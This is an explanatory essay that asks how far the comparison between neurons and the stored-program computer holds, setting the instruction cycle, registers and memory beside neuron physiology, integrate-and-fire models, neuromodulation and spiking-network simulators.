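# Neurons and the von Neumann machine: how far the comparison between brains and computers holds

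## How a stored-program computer works and how a neuron works

A conventional computer carries out a list of instructions one after another and keeps that list in the same memory as the numbers it works on. Engineers call this design the von Neumann machine, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described it in a 1945 report. A neuron is a cell of the nervous system that receives signals from other cells and, when enough of them arrive close together, sends a brief electrical pulse to thousands more. Scientists began comparing the two in the 1940s, before any computer of this kind had run, and the comparison is still common. People speak of the brain as storing and processing information, researchers estimate how much computing power would match a brain's, and the artificial neural networks behind current AI systems are named after neurons, though they run on computer chips.

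The comparison is hard to judge as a whole but easier to judge part by part. A computer has an instruction cycle, registers, a memory with addresses, a clock and a program, and for each of these one can ask whether a neuron, a circuit of neurons or a whole brain has anything that does the same job. Answering requires a fairly exact idea of what each part does in a computer and how a neuron works.

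### The von Neumann machine

A von Neumann machine is a computer that keeps instructions and data in one memory, separate from the processor that works on them. *The von Neumann Architecture*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Systems*, lists five units: memory, a control unit, a processing unit, and units for input and output such as keyboards, screens and disks. The control and processing units together make up the central processing unit, or CPU. Sets of parallel wires called buses connect the units. One carries addresses, another carries data, and a control bus carries signals such as "read" and "write".

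Memory can be pictured as a long row of numbered cells. The processor can read or replace the contents of any cell in a single step by giving the cell's number, called its address. A textbook extract on a Stonehill College page calls this large, directly addressable memory the hallmark of the design. In modern machines each address refers to one byte, or eight bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1), so a 32-bit address can pick out about four billion bytes.

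The processing unit contains the arithmetic/logic unit, which adds, subtracts and performs logical operations. It also contains registers, which are small storage cells in a processor that an instruction can name, write and read exactly. The control unit tracks execution with two special registers. The program counter holds the memory address of the next instruction, and the instruction register holds the current instruction.

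With these parts the machine repeats one loop, the fetch-decode-execute cycle. To fetch an instruction, the control unit puts the address from the program counter on the address bus and a read signal on the control bus. Memory sends the contents of that cell over the data bus to the instruction register, and the control unit advances the program counter to the address of the next instruction. To decode the instruction, the control unit separates the bits that specify the operation from the bits that specify where to find the operands, which are the numbers to work on, and brings them in. The arithmetic unit then executes the operation. Dive into Systems counts writing the result back to memory as a fourth step; other teaching materials include it in execution.

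Nothing in a memory cell marks its contents as an instruction or a number. The machine treats the bits as an instruction if it fetches them from the address in the program counter, and as a number if an instruction fetches them as an operand. The program counter normally moves to the next address, but a conditional branch instruction puts a different address into it if, for example, some register holds zero. This lets a program repeat or skip instructions depending on its results so far.

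### A three-instruction program

*A Simple Program*, a lecture handout from the University of Central Oklahoma, contains a program that adds two numbers on a small teaching computer. The program takes up seven memory cells, including its data and a final halt instruction. The handout shows the cells' contents in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that uses the digits 0 to 9 and A to F.

| Address | Contents | Meaning |
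|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1104 | Load the number at address 104 |
| 101 | 3105 | Add the number at address 105 |
| 102 | 2106 | Store the result at address 106 |
| 103 | 7000 | Halt |
| 104 | 0023 | The number 35 |
| 105 | FFE9 | The number −23 |
| 106 | 0000 | Zero, until the program replaces it |

The first digit of each instruction stands for the operation (1 for load, 3 for add, 2 for store, 7 for halt), and the other three give an address. For example, 3105 means "add whatever is at address 105".

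The program uses three registers besides the program counter (PC) and instruction register (IR). The memory address register (MAR) holds the address for a read or write. The memory buffer register (MBR) holds a number moving to or from memory. The accumulator (AC) holds the running result. The table below shows the contents of all five registers after each step, with codes and addresses in hexadecimal and data in decimal.

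| Instruction | After this step | PC | IR | MAR | MBR | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| Load 104 | Fetch | 101 | 1104 | 100 | – | – |
| | Decode | 101 | 1104 | 104 | – | – |
| | Get operand | 101 | 1104 | 104 | 35 | – |
| | Execute | 101 | 1104 | 104 | 35 | 35 |
| Add 105 | Fetch | 102 | 3105 | 101 | 35 | 35 |
| | Decode | 102 | 3105 | 105 | 35 | 35 |
| | Get operand | 102 | 3105 | 105 | −23 | 35 |
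| | Execute | 102 | 3105 | 105 | −23 | 12 |
| Store 106 | Fetch | 103 | 2106 | 102 | −23 | 12 |
| | Decode | 103 | 2106 | 106 | −23 | 12 |
| | Execute | 103 | 2106 | 106 | 12 | 12 |

The program counter starts at 100. To fetch an instruction, the machine copies 100 into the address register, copies the instruction 1104 from cell 100 into the instruction register, and raises the counter to 101. It decodes 1104 as operation 1, a load, and address 104, and puts 104 in the address register. It then copies the number 35 from cell 104 into the buffer register and executes the load by copying 35 into the accumulator.

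The add instruction works the same way until its last step, when the arithmetic unit adds −23 to the 35 already in the accumulator and leaves 12 there. The store instruction, which needs no operand from memory, copies 12 from the accumulator to the buffer register and from there into cell 106, overwriting the zero.

The program counter now holds 103, the address of the halt instruction. Without that instruction, the counter would advance to 104, and the machine would fetch the number 35 stored there and execute it as whatever operation the code 0023 stands for.

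### The neuron

A typical neuron has three parts. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, describes them in terms borrowed from computing, which it puts in quotation marks. The dendrites, branches that receive most of the cell's inputs, are the "input device". The soma, or cell body, is the "central processing unit". The axon, a long fibre that carries the cell's output to other neurons, is the "output device".

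A neuron's membrane potential is the voltage across its outer membrane. With no input, it rests at about −65 millivolts (thousandths of a volt), with the inside negative relative to the outside. Inputs arrive at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another, and raise or lower the potential.

At a chemical synapse, the most common type in vertebrates, a narrow gap separates the two cells. When a pulse reaches the end of the sending cell's axon, it sets off a chain of biochemical steps that releases molecules of a transmitter substance into the gap. Receptors in the receiving cell's membrane bind the transmitter and cause channels to open, either directly or through further chemical steps. Charged atoms flow through the channels and change the cell's membrane potential. The signal therefore goes from electrical to chemical and back to electrical. Some neurons also have electrical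 synapses, where membrane proteins connect the two cells directly.

An excitatory synapse makes the receiving cell's potential less negative. An inhibitory synapse usually makes it more negative. Either way the effect of one incoming pulse is a small bump in voltage that rises and then dies away. The strength of a synapse's effect is its synaptic weight. As long as there are only a few inputs the bumps simply add up, and the membrane potential *u* at time *t* is

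*u*(*t*) = *u*rest + ε₁(*t* − *t*₁) + ε₂(*t* − *t*₂) + …

where *u*rest is the resting value, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times of the incoming pulses, and each ε is the bump that one pulse causes, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition.

When the summed inputs raise the cell's potential to a threshold some 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, the cell produces a spike, also called an action potential. This pulse of about 100 millivolts lasts one or two milliseconds and travels down the axon without changing shape. The potential then often dips below its resting value before recovering. The cell cannot fire again during the spike or just after it, and for a while after that it needs stronger input than usual to fire.

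A single excitatory input raises a neuron's membrane potential by about 1 millivolt. Suppose a cell's threshold is −40 millivolts, 25 above rest, and every input counts for exactly 1 millivolt. Twenty-four excitatory inputs arriving at the same instant bring the membrane to −41 millivolts, so the cell does not spike and the potential sinks back to rest. A twenty-fifth input would have set off a full-sized spike. If ten inhibitory inputs of the same size arrive at the same time, the cell needs thirty-five excitatory ones. Inputs spread out in time do less, because the effect of the early ones fades before the late ones arrive. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that a neuron usually needs 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short window to fire.

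All spikes of a given neuron look much alike, so their shape carries no information. Their timing and number can differ. The number of spikes per second is the firing rate.

A neuron has far more synapses than the few dozen inputs needed to make it fire. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* uses electron microscope images to reconstruct brain tissue containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. About 84,000 of the cells are neurons, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2025). That is about 6,000 synapses per neuron, so fifty inputs are less than one per cent of a neuron's synapses.

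The human figure is higher. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* describes a cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, that surgeons removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. The sample has about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Glia, the brain's supporting cells, outnumber neurons two to one, so there are at most 19,000 neurons, with an average of roughly 8,000 synapses or more each. A single pyramidal neuron, a common cortical type with a triangular cell body, can form about 30,000 synapses, 90 per cent of them excitatory, according to the review *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*. A neuron in vertebrate cortex often sends output to more than 10,000 others.

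This account treats the whole cell as one summing unit and ignores its branches. Modellers call this simplification the point neuron, and Gerstner and colleagues offer it as a rough first approximation.

### From neurons to the EDVAC report

The comparison between neurons and computers began with the neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts started from the all-or-none spike. They noticed that a neuron either fires at a given moment or does not, much as a proposition is either true or false, so they could write the firing of each cell as a proposition and the wiring between cells as logical relations among propositions.

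To do this, McCulloch and Pitts simplified the neuron. Their cell fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a short window, and a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The only significant delay is at the synapse, and the wiring never changes. In Gerstner and colleagues' model, inhibition only subtracts from excitation, but McCulloch and Pitts proved that the choice between these two kinds of inhibition doesn't affect what networks can do, apart from timing.

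The number and type of synapses then determine which logical operation a cell performs. Suppose a cell needs two active synapses to fire. If cells A and B each make one synapse on it, it fires only when both fire, which is AND. If A and B each make two synapses, either is enough, which is OR. If A makes two excitatory synapses and B makes one inhibitory synapse, the cell fires when A fires and B does not.

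Their worked example is an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one held there longer feels only cold. Their model divides time into steps of one synaptic delay. The "heat" cell fires at step *t* if the heat receptor fired at *t* − 1, or if the cold receptor fired at *t* − 3 and was silent at *t* − 2. The "cold" cell fires at *t* if the cold receptor fired at both *t* − 2 and *t* − 1. A touch one step long therefore excites only the heat cell, while a longer touch excites the cold cell without first exciting the heat cell.

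The paper also describes how a network gets from one moment to the next. The state of a system is whatever it carries from one moment to the next that affects its response to new input. A state machine is a system whose next state depends on its present state and input by a fixed rule, with no stored list of instructions. A McCulloch-Pitts network is a state machine whose state is the pattern of cells now firing and whose rule is the wiring. If the wiring contains loops, activity can circulate in them indefinitely, so the present state may depend on events from any time in the past. McCulloch and Pitts added briefly that a network supplied with a tape to read and write could compute whatever a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of computation, can.

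McCulloch and Pitts did not think they had described real nerve cells. They showed that an imaginary network of unchanging cells could produce the same behaviour as real neurons whose sensitivity changes with use, but they said that this equivalence was formal and did not explain the biology.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced von Neumann to McCulloch and Pitts's paper. Von Neumann was then working with the University of Pennsylvania team that was building ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, and planning its successor, EDVAC. By April 1945 he had prepared the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which describes a machine that stores programs as numbers in a large rewritable memory, together with the data. The historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley note in *Communications of the ACM* that the draft cites only McCulloch and Pitts. Von Neumann drew his circuits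 in a notation of abstract neurons and called the main components "organs" and the storage "memory". Calvin Mooers, a mathematician on a Navy computer project, recalled a meeting at which von Neumann went straight into a logical discussion in the neuron symbolism. The team could not follow because the symbolism did not come from electronics.

Haigh and Priestley conclude that the neuron notation was a convenient way to describe digital logic and did not inspire the architecture. Historians also dispute how much of the design belongs to von Neumann and how much to J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly of the ENIAC team. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas gives a practical reason for the design. Early computers depended on vacuum tubes, which were expensive and burned out often, so it made sense to build one small processor and move bits to it from a separate memory. During the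 1950s, "stored-program computer" replaced "EDVAC-like computer" as the name for such machines.

EDVAC was a digital design. A digital signal consists of discrete symbols whose order and type carry the content, like the bits in a register. An analog signal has a magnitude that varies with the quantity it represents, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. Analog machines also existed at the time. Piccinini, in *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, mentions the differential analyzers, which solved systems of equations by integrating continuous functions and which engineers later called analog computers. Von Neumann returned to the nervous system at the end of his life, in the unfinished lectures that Yale published in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*. According to Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, most of that short book concerns the differences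 between brains and computers.

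## The instruction cycle set beside a neuron's response to input

In *Cached Thoughts* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls it a puzzle that the brain works at all when most neurons fire 10 to 20 times a second, and 200 times at most. He cites the hundred-step rule, which limits any quick mental operation to a hundred neural steps in a row. He asks readers to imagine writing programs for "100Hz CPUs", processors that run at a hundred cycles a second, even with a hundred billion of them. He guesses that a programmer would store earlier results and look them up, and that most human thinking works this way. One commenter asked "what's the instruction set of the neuron?" and whether it was more advanced than add, subtract, multiply and divide, and got the reply "Yes" with no further detail.

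An instruction set is the list of operations a processor can carry out, with the codes for them. The small teaching computer in the last section had codes for load, add, store and halt. Yudkowsky's argument about speed works whether or not neurons have anything like those codes, but the commenter's question depends on their having them, or at least something that a neuron fetches, decodes and executes. It helps to look for this in a neuron simple enough to follow moment by moment, like the three-instruction program.

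### A neuron followed through time

The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. A cell's membrane is a good insulator, so charge that flows into the cell builds up on it, as on a capacitor. The insulation is not perfect, so some of the charge leaks away, as through a resistor. The section on *Integrate-And-Fire Models* in Neuronal Dynamics derives the model from this picture. An input current *I* splits into a part that leaks out and a part that charges the membrane:

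*I* = (*V* − *V*rest)/*R* + *C* d*V*/d*t*

Here *V* is the membrane potential, *V*rest its resting value, *R* the membrane's resistance and *C* its capacitance. Multiplying by *R* and writing τ for *RC* gives

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*rest) + *R*·*I*

The left side is the voltage's rate of change, scaled by the time constant τ. On the right, the first term pulls the voltage back towards rest, more strongly the further away it is. The second term, the drive, pushes the voltage up. The model also has a rule that when *V* reaches a threshold, the cell spikes and *V* drops to a reset value. The model leaves out the shape of the spike because all spikes of a given cell look much the same.

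Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the resting potential is −70 millivolts and the threshold is −50. These are round numbers in a realistic range. Naud and Gerstner put the firing point at about −55 to −50 millivolts, and Neuronal Dynamics gives a typical τ nearer 10 milliseconds. If a constant current starts at time zero, the voltage follows

*V*(*t*) = *V*rest + *R*·*I* (1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

The voltage rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off at *V*rest + *R*·*I*. The cell spikes once the voltage has risen 20 millivolts, which takes *t* = τ ln(*RI*/(*RI* − 20)), with *RI* in millivolts. A drive of 30 millivolts produces a spike after 20 ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds, and a drive of 25 millivolts produces one after 20 ln 5, or about 32 milliseconds. A drive of 15 millivolts never produces one, because the voltage levels off at −55 millivolts, below the threshold.

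| Time | Drive 30 mV | Drive 25 mV | Drive 15 mV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | −70.0 | −70.0 | −70.0 |
| 10 ms | −58.2 | −60.2 | −64.1 |
| 20 ms | −51.0 | −54.2 | −60.5 |
| 30 ms | spiked at 22 ms | −50.6 | −58.3 |
| 40 ms | | spiked at 32 ms | −57.0 |

If the voltage resets to −70 millivolts after each spike and the current stays on, it climbs to threshold again. NYU's *integrate and fire* handout allows 4 milliseconds for the spike and recovery. With that allowance, the cell with the 30-millivolt drive fires about 38 times a second, and the cell with the 25-millivolt drive fires about 28 times.

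The model is crude. Neuromatch, an online course in computational neuroscience, points out that it adds up inputs linearly and that the membrane potential of a real neuron changes much faster near threshold. A real neuron's input-output rule is much more complex, but the simple version is enough to look for the steps of an instruction cycle.

### Fetch

The processor running the three-instruction program begins each cycle by putting an address on the bus. Memory returns data only after the control unit sends that address and a read signal.

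A processor requests its instructions and data, but a neuron receives input whenever other cells fire, whether it is at rest or a millivolt below threshold. The input follows no schedule. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) describes spiking in mammalian networks as irregular, asynchronous, sparse and delayed. The gaps between one cell's spikes look random, any two cells mostly fire at different times, and each fires only a few times a second. A spike takes from a fraction of a millisecond to several milliseconds to have its effect, depending on how far it travels. A processor that needs a number from slow memory waits for it, whereas the model neuron's voltage sinks towards rest between inputs, so the effects of early inputs have partly gone by the time a late one arrives.

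A logic gate inside the processor is a closer match to a neuron than the instruction cycle is. An AND gate responds to whatever is on its two input wires and issues no addresses, because the wiring determines where its inputs come from. The same is true of McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons.

Some theorists propose a kind of addressing in the brain, but they place it in circuits. *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) describes a hypothesis in which activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would act as a pointer. It would select which other part may store or send out information, acting through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Even if this is right, the pointer is a pattern across many cells, and each of those cells still receives only what its synapses deliver.

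### Decode

In the instruction 3105, the first digit makes the machine add. If that digit were 2, the machine would store a number at address 105. A cell's spikes all look alike, so a single spike can't carry a code for what the receiving cell should do with it. Whether the spike raises or lowers that cell's voltage, and by how much, depends on the synapse where it arrives. Excitation and inhibition are in that sense a neuron's add and subtract, but the wiring fixes the choice between them in advance.

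A better candidate for an operation code is a signal that changes how a cell responds to its other inputs. Neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as acetylcholine, noradrenaline, serotonin, histamine and dopamine released by particular groups of neurons, have this effect. Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe (2025), in *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape*, gathered 30 voltage traces from seven types of neuron, some in normal conditions and some under one of five neuromodulators. They fitted the traces with an extended integrate-and-fire equation, whose second variable makes a cell harder to excite as it keeps firing.

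In these fits, the modulators either switched a cell to a different kind of spiking or strengthened or weakened the kind it already had. In human cortical cells, serotonin and histamine tended to cause a switch, while noradrenaline reinforced the existing kind. The data are limited because the team read the traces off published figures and often had only one to fit. To allow for this, they kept the 16 best fits for each condition.

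In the worked example, the cell with the 15-millivolt drive never fires. A modulator that closed enough of the membrane's leak channels to cut the leak by 40 per cent, and changed nothing else, would raise *R*. The same current would then give a drive of 25 millivolts, τ would rise to about 33 milliseconds because it is *R* times *C*, and the cell would spike after about 54 milliseconds. The modulator would change the cell's response to the same input, which is roughly what one would want from an operation code.

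Thalamocortical neurons in the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, are the best candidates for neurons with two instructions. When their membrane potential is above about −60 millivolts, they fire steadily, at a rate that rises linearly with their input. Below about −65 millivolts, they fire stereotyped high-frequency bursts instead (*Analysis of the role of the low threshold currents IT and Ih*). Neuromodulators can move the cells from one range to the other (*Thalamic neuromodulation and its implications for executive networks*, a review). Steady firing seems to pass a signal on more accurately, and bursts may be better at marking that something has changed.

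Operation codes and neuromodulators both act physically. A modulator opens and closes channels, and *Dynamic DNA Processing* (2013) describes how a CPU's control logic produces signals that open and close lines at each step of the cycle. They differ in how long they act and how much they affect. A processor receives a new code with every instruction, and that code applies only to that instruction. Neuromodulators, as Guarino and colleagues note, spread diffusely and usually have longer-lasting effects than ordinary transmitters, so one release changes the way many cells respond to many inputs.

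The machine also adds every time it reads the code 3, whereas the effect of noradrenaline depends on the type of cell and the amount present. It strengthens the synaptic responses of regularly spiking cells in layer 5 of the cortex and weakens those of bursting ones, according to *Cholinergic and Noradrenergic Modulation of Corticothalamic Synaptic Input From Layer 6*. The review *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function* describes an inverted U, in which moderate levels work best and both low and high levels impair performance. An instruction to add doesn't vary by degree, so neuromodulators seem more like the sensitivity setting on an instrument than an instruction.

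Gating in the dendrites is the other serious candidate. Some cortical neurons have a long branch that reaches towards the surface of the brain, and how strongly its input affects the cell depends on the animal's state. The modelling paper *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics* represents this with an adjustable connection between the branch and the cell body, which it sets to zero to mimic anaesthesia. Drugs can also change the branch's excitability. In *Adrenergic Modulation Regulates the Dendritic Excitability of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, Labarrera, Deitcher and colleagues gave awake mice guanfacine, which activates one type of noradrenaline receptor, and calcium signals in the branch became more likely.

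These changes are again broad and slow, but gating need not be. Marcus and colleagues list a proposal in which inhibition on particular parts of a dendrite blocks some inputs and lets others through, routing information from moment to moment. This would be the nearest thing to decoding in a single cell, because one input would determine what happens to another. It would still fall short of an instruction. A processor's arithmetic unit also has control inputs that select between operations such as addition and logical AND, but that doesn't make the unit a computer. It becomes part of one when a control unit feeds it a sequence of selections from memory.

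That leaves the commenter's question largely unanswered at the level of the cell. Marcus and colleagues want a catalogue of mechanisms "akin to the basic instructions in a microprocessor", but its entries are tasks for circuits, such as holding something in working memory, adjusting gain, routing information and putting events in order. They call their table a preliminary guess, and several of its entries have two or more rival explanations.

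### Execute, and what comes next

The neuron matches the execution step better, since it turns inputs into an output. But an arithmetic unit adds 35 and −23 and gets 12 however long the addition takes, while a neuron's output depends on how long its input lasts. A drive of 30 millivolts that lasts 22 milliseconds produces a spike. The same drive for 20 milliseconds brings the voltage to −51 millivolts, and then it sinks back without producing an output.

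Voltages inside a processor also change continuously, but engineers make the clock slow enough for every voltage to settle before the next step begins, so only the settled values matter. A neuron has no moment at which its voltage counts as settled. The rows in the table above are times picked for convenience, whereas the rows in the trace of the three-instruction program are the machine's own steps. The neuron's result, a spike, travels to wherever the axon ends instead of being stored at an address.

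After the store instruction, the teaching computer's program counter held 103, the address of the next instruction. After a spike, the model neuron's voltage returns to −70, which is not an address. What the cell does next depends on that voltage and on later input. A program counter can be built from idealised spiking cells, but it takes a group of them. In *A boundary between universality and non-universality in spiking neural P systems* (2009), six control neurons hold a number of spikes that encodes the next instruction, and other neurons carry it out.

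### A processor with one instruction

The best defence of the commenter's picture drops the claim that neurons use instruction codes but keeps the claim that they work like processors. *What do we mean when we say the brain computes?*, an essay by an experimental neuroscientist, treats the single neuron as the straightforward case of computing, in which the cell transforms synaptic inputs into a spike. A commenter on the essay objects that this is too simple for both brains and computers, because both have internal states that change. The commenter writes the function as *f*: *I* × *S* → *O* × *S*, which takes an input and the present state and gives an output and a new state.

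An integrate-and-fire neuron could be described as a processor with a single instruction, "update", which it carries out repeatedly. Its state is its voltage, and its output is a spike or no spike. Its response to an input depends on that state. Suppose the 30-millivolt drive lasts 20 milliseconds, stops for 20, and starts again. During the pause the voltage falls from −51 to −63 millivolts but does not reach rest, so the second drive produces a spike after about 17 milliseconds, whereas a rested cell needs 22.

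A machine can have an instruction cycle with only one instruction. Computer scientists have designed machines whose sole instruction is to subtract one number from another and jump if the result is zero or less, and with enough memory such a machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. It still fetches each instruction, which consists of the addresses of the two numbers and the address to jump to. The program is the list of those addresses. Without it, the machine would be only a circuit that subtracts, and a different list makes the same hardware do a different job.

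A neuron has no list of instructions. Its membrane, channels and synapses determine how it responds, and making it do something else means changing them. The defence does establish that a neuron is a state machine, as a McCulloch-Pitts network is, though its voltage changes continuously. A thermostat is also a state machine, and so is a whole computer if the contents of its memory count as part of its state. A stored-program machine differs from other state machines because its state includes instructions that it fetches and executes. Yudkowsky's point about speed still holds, because a chain of slow state machines takes as long as a chain of equally slow processors.

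### The simulator's cycle

One likely source of the confusion is that many people meet the neuron as a computer program. The Neuromatch course, for example, has students write the integrate-and-fire model in the programming language Python. The program cuts time into short steps of length Δ*t* and at each one computes

new *V* = *V* + (Δ*t*/τ) × (−(*V* − *V*rest) + *R*·*I*)

With steps of 1 millisecond and a drive of 30 millivolts, the voltage goes from −70 to −68.5 millivolts, then to about −67.1, and crosses the threshold on step 22. At every step the computer reads the old voltage from memory, computes the new one and writes it back. This cycle of fetching and executing looks like something the neuron does.

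Large simulators work in a similar way. According to *Neuron update algorithms* in the NEST documentation, this widely used simulator of spiking networks advances each model cell's state as if no spikes had come in, adds the effect of those that did, checks the threshold and, if the cell has crossed it, sends out a spike. NEST may reorder these steps to save computing time, which a real cell can't do.

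Between updates the program has to deliver the spikes, and Pronold and colleagues found that in large networks of simple model cells this takes most of the simulation time. For every spike, the processor has to access what are in effect random places in memory to find the target cells. Their redesigned method halved the number of instructions needed for delivery and cut simulation time by up to 40 per cent, after which the main obstacle was waiting for memory. In the brain, the axon already ends at its targets, so no lookup is needed.

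Szczerek and Podobas (2025), in *IzhiRISC-V*, implemented the simulator's cycle in hardware. Their model neuron is slightly more complex, with two state variables. Updating one neuron by one time step, including the decay of its input current, takes 19 ordinary operations, so they built a processor with special instructions for the update. One instruction takes the neuron's two variables, its input current and the memory address of its state. It computes the new state, writes it to that address, and returns 1 if the neuron spiked and 0 if it did not.

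The commenter asked about an instruction set inside a neuron, but here the instruction set contains a neuron, as a 32-bit word of data that the processor works on. Another instruction loads four numbers that determine whether the cell fires steadily or in bursts. The most natural way to simulate a neuromodulator would be to change those numbers.

Chips modelled on the brain can have the same loop. UC San Diego's *Visualizing the Network's Signal Processing in Hardware* describes a design that adds the weights of incoming spikes to each neuron's total, applies the leak, checks the threshold and writes the new state to memory. Other designs have no loop like this. Szczerek and Podobas write that the first brain-inspired systems, from the 1980s, used analog electronics, and some chips still do. On an analog chip, a capacitor can charge and leak as the equation describes, with no stored voltage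 for a processor to fetch and no time step to choose.

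## What a neuron holds between inputs, and whether it resembles a register

The model neuron in the last section keeps only its voltage from one moment to the next. A real neuron keeps many quantities that affect its response to new input, and some of them last for hours. Whether these quantities resemble registers depends on how each one gets its value, how long it keeps that value, and what happens to the value when the cell uses it.

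### What a neuron carries, and for how long

When input stops, the membrane potential leaks back towards rest. If an input has pushed the voltage away from rest by Δ*V*, the displacement left after a time *t* is

Δ*V*(*t*) = Δ*V* × e^(−*t*/τ)

With a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds, a 10-millivolt displacement of the membrane voltage falls to 10 × e^(−3), or about 0.5 millivolts, in 60 milliseconds. A single new excitatory input adds about 1 millivolt, which is more than remains of the earlier displacement.

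Measured time constants fall on both sides of 20 milliseconds. *In vitro characterization of intrinsic properties and local synaptic inputs* reports a mean of 15 milliseconds for 25 cells from macaque motor cortex. The simulation study *Increased Signal Delays and Unaltered Synaptic Input Pattern Recognition* uses a measured mean of 32.5 milliseconds for pyramidal cells in layer III of mouse cortex. The table shows how much of a 10-millivolt displacement remains in each case.

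| Time | τ = 15 ms | τ = 20 ms | τ = 32.5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 2.6 mV | 3.7 mV | 5.4 mV |
| 40 ms | 0.7 mV | 1.4 mV | 2.9 mV |
| 60 ms | 0.2 mV | 0.5 mV | 1.6 mV |
| 100 ms | 0.01 mV | 0.07 mV | 0.5 mV |

A spike also changes the state of the ion channels. The sodium channels that produce it inactivate and take a few milliseconds to recover, so the cell can't fire again immediately. The calcium channels behind the thalamic bursts described in the last section recover more slowly. They inactivate at ordinary voltages and recover only after the cell has spent about a tenth of a second well below that range, so a burst depends on the cell's recent voltage as well as its present one.

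Spikes let calcium into the cell too. Calcium opens potassium channels that make the cell harder to excite, so a cell under constant drive fires quickly at first and then slows down, an effect called spike-frequency adaptation. *Density-based clustering* (2017) models this with a calcium variable that rises with each of the cell's spikes, decays with its own time constant and subtracts from the drive. If each spike adds one unit and the time constant is 200 milliseconds, a cell that fires 10 times a second has about 2 units on average, and one that fires 20 times a second has about 4. The calcium level tracks the recent firing rate, but less than one per cent of it remains a second after firing stops. A cell with plenty of calcium-binding proteins can absorb the inflow and keep firing fast for longer, according to *Sketch of a novel approach to a neural model* (2026).

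Synapses keep a trace of their own recent use. After several spikes in quick succession, some release less transmitter because they have used up their ready supply, and others release more because calcium has built up in the axon's ending. These changes usually fade within a few seconds. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* describes a family of theories in which they let the brain hold something in mind briefly without continuous firing. Since much of the change happens in the ending of the sending cell's axon, one neuron can have a separate trace at each of thousands of outputs.

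Over minutes, a whole cell can become easier or harder to excite. The modelling study *Synaptic and nonsynaptic plasticity approximating probabilistic inference* uses a time constant of 60 seconds for this, similar to the pace of such changes in cells of the visual cortex and the cerebellum. Changes in which proteins the cell makes are slower. According to *Sketch of a novel approach to a neural model*, existing receptors change over milliseconds, receptors move into and out of the membrane over seconds to minutes, and new proteins are made over hours. The paper calls the reading-out of genes a "write-once" memory event because the cell then keeps its new balance of proteins more or less indefinitely. This is a position paper that one of its two reviewers did not approve, but the spread of time scales is not the contentious part.

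| State | Lasts roughly | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium-channel inactivation | A few milliseconds | Each spike |
| Membrane potential | Tens of milliseconds | Every input; a spike resets it |
| Inactivation of low-threshold calcium channels | A tenth of a second | Time spent at high or low voltage |
| Internal calcium and adaptation | Tenths of a second, sometimes longer | The cell's own spikes |
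| Short-term synaptic change | Up to a few seconds | Spikes sent across that synapse |
| Excitability | Minutes or longer | Sustained activity |
| Gene expression | Hours or longer | Strong or repeated signals |

The entries for channels, calcium and synapses are orders of magnitude, and they vary a good deal between types of cell.

### What makes a register a register

In the trace of the three-instruction program, the load instruction put 35 in the accumulator, and exactly 35 stayed there while the machine fetched and decoded the next instruction. The store instruction later copied 12 out of the accumulator and left 12 in it. This works because an instruction can name the register, write any value into it regardless of what was there before, and read the value without changing it, and because the value does not fade between instructions.

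Every state in the table fades or drifts, except perhaps the slowest, but the main memory of most computers also leaks. It stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the memory chip has to rewrite every bit roughly every 64 milliseconds. Because a bit has only two permitted values, a weakened 1 is still recognisably a 1, and the chip can restore it to full strength. A membrane potential has no permitted values to which it could be restored. If a cell with a 20-millisecond time constant sits 0.5 millivolts above rest, that could be what is left of 10 millivolts from 60 milliseconds ago or of 5 millivolts from 46 milliseconds ago, and the voltage alone is not enough to determine which.

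Reading a value held in a neuron also tends to change it, unlike reading a register. The closest a neuron comes to reading its membrane potential is comparing it with the spike threshold. This produces a spike or no spike, and a spike resets the potential. A synapse's short-term strength has an effect only when a spike crosses the synapse, and that spike changes the strength. The calcium level acts by slowing the cell's firing, which lowers the calcium. Slow changes in excitability and gene expression are more like a register in this respect, because one spike barely affects them.

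Writing to a register replaces the old value, whereas input to a neuron nearly always adds to or subtracts from the voltage already there. The reset after a spike is an exception, because it brings the voltage to about the same value whatever it was before, but it can write only that one value. In the chemistry inside the cell, the effect of a signal may depend even more heavily on what is already there. *Sketch of a novel approach to a neural model* gives the example of cyclic AMP, a small messenger molecule. When the cell is making little of it, only a very strong signal has any effect, but when it accumulates, the same sort of signal can change which genes the cell expresses.

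Being named by instructions is not a clear-cut way to tell a register from a neuron, because no instruction on the teaching computer names the memory address register, which the control unit fills as part of the cycle. Like the accumulator, though, that register has a control signal that determines at each step whether it takes in what is on its input wires or keeps what it has. A neuron's membrane has no such signal and takes in whatever arrives.

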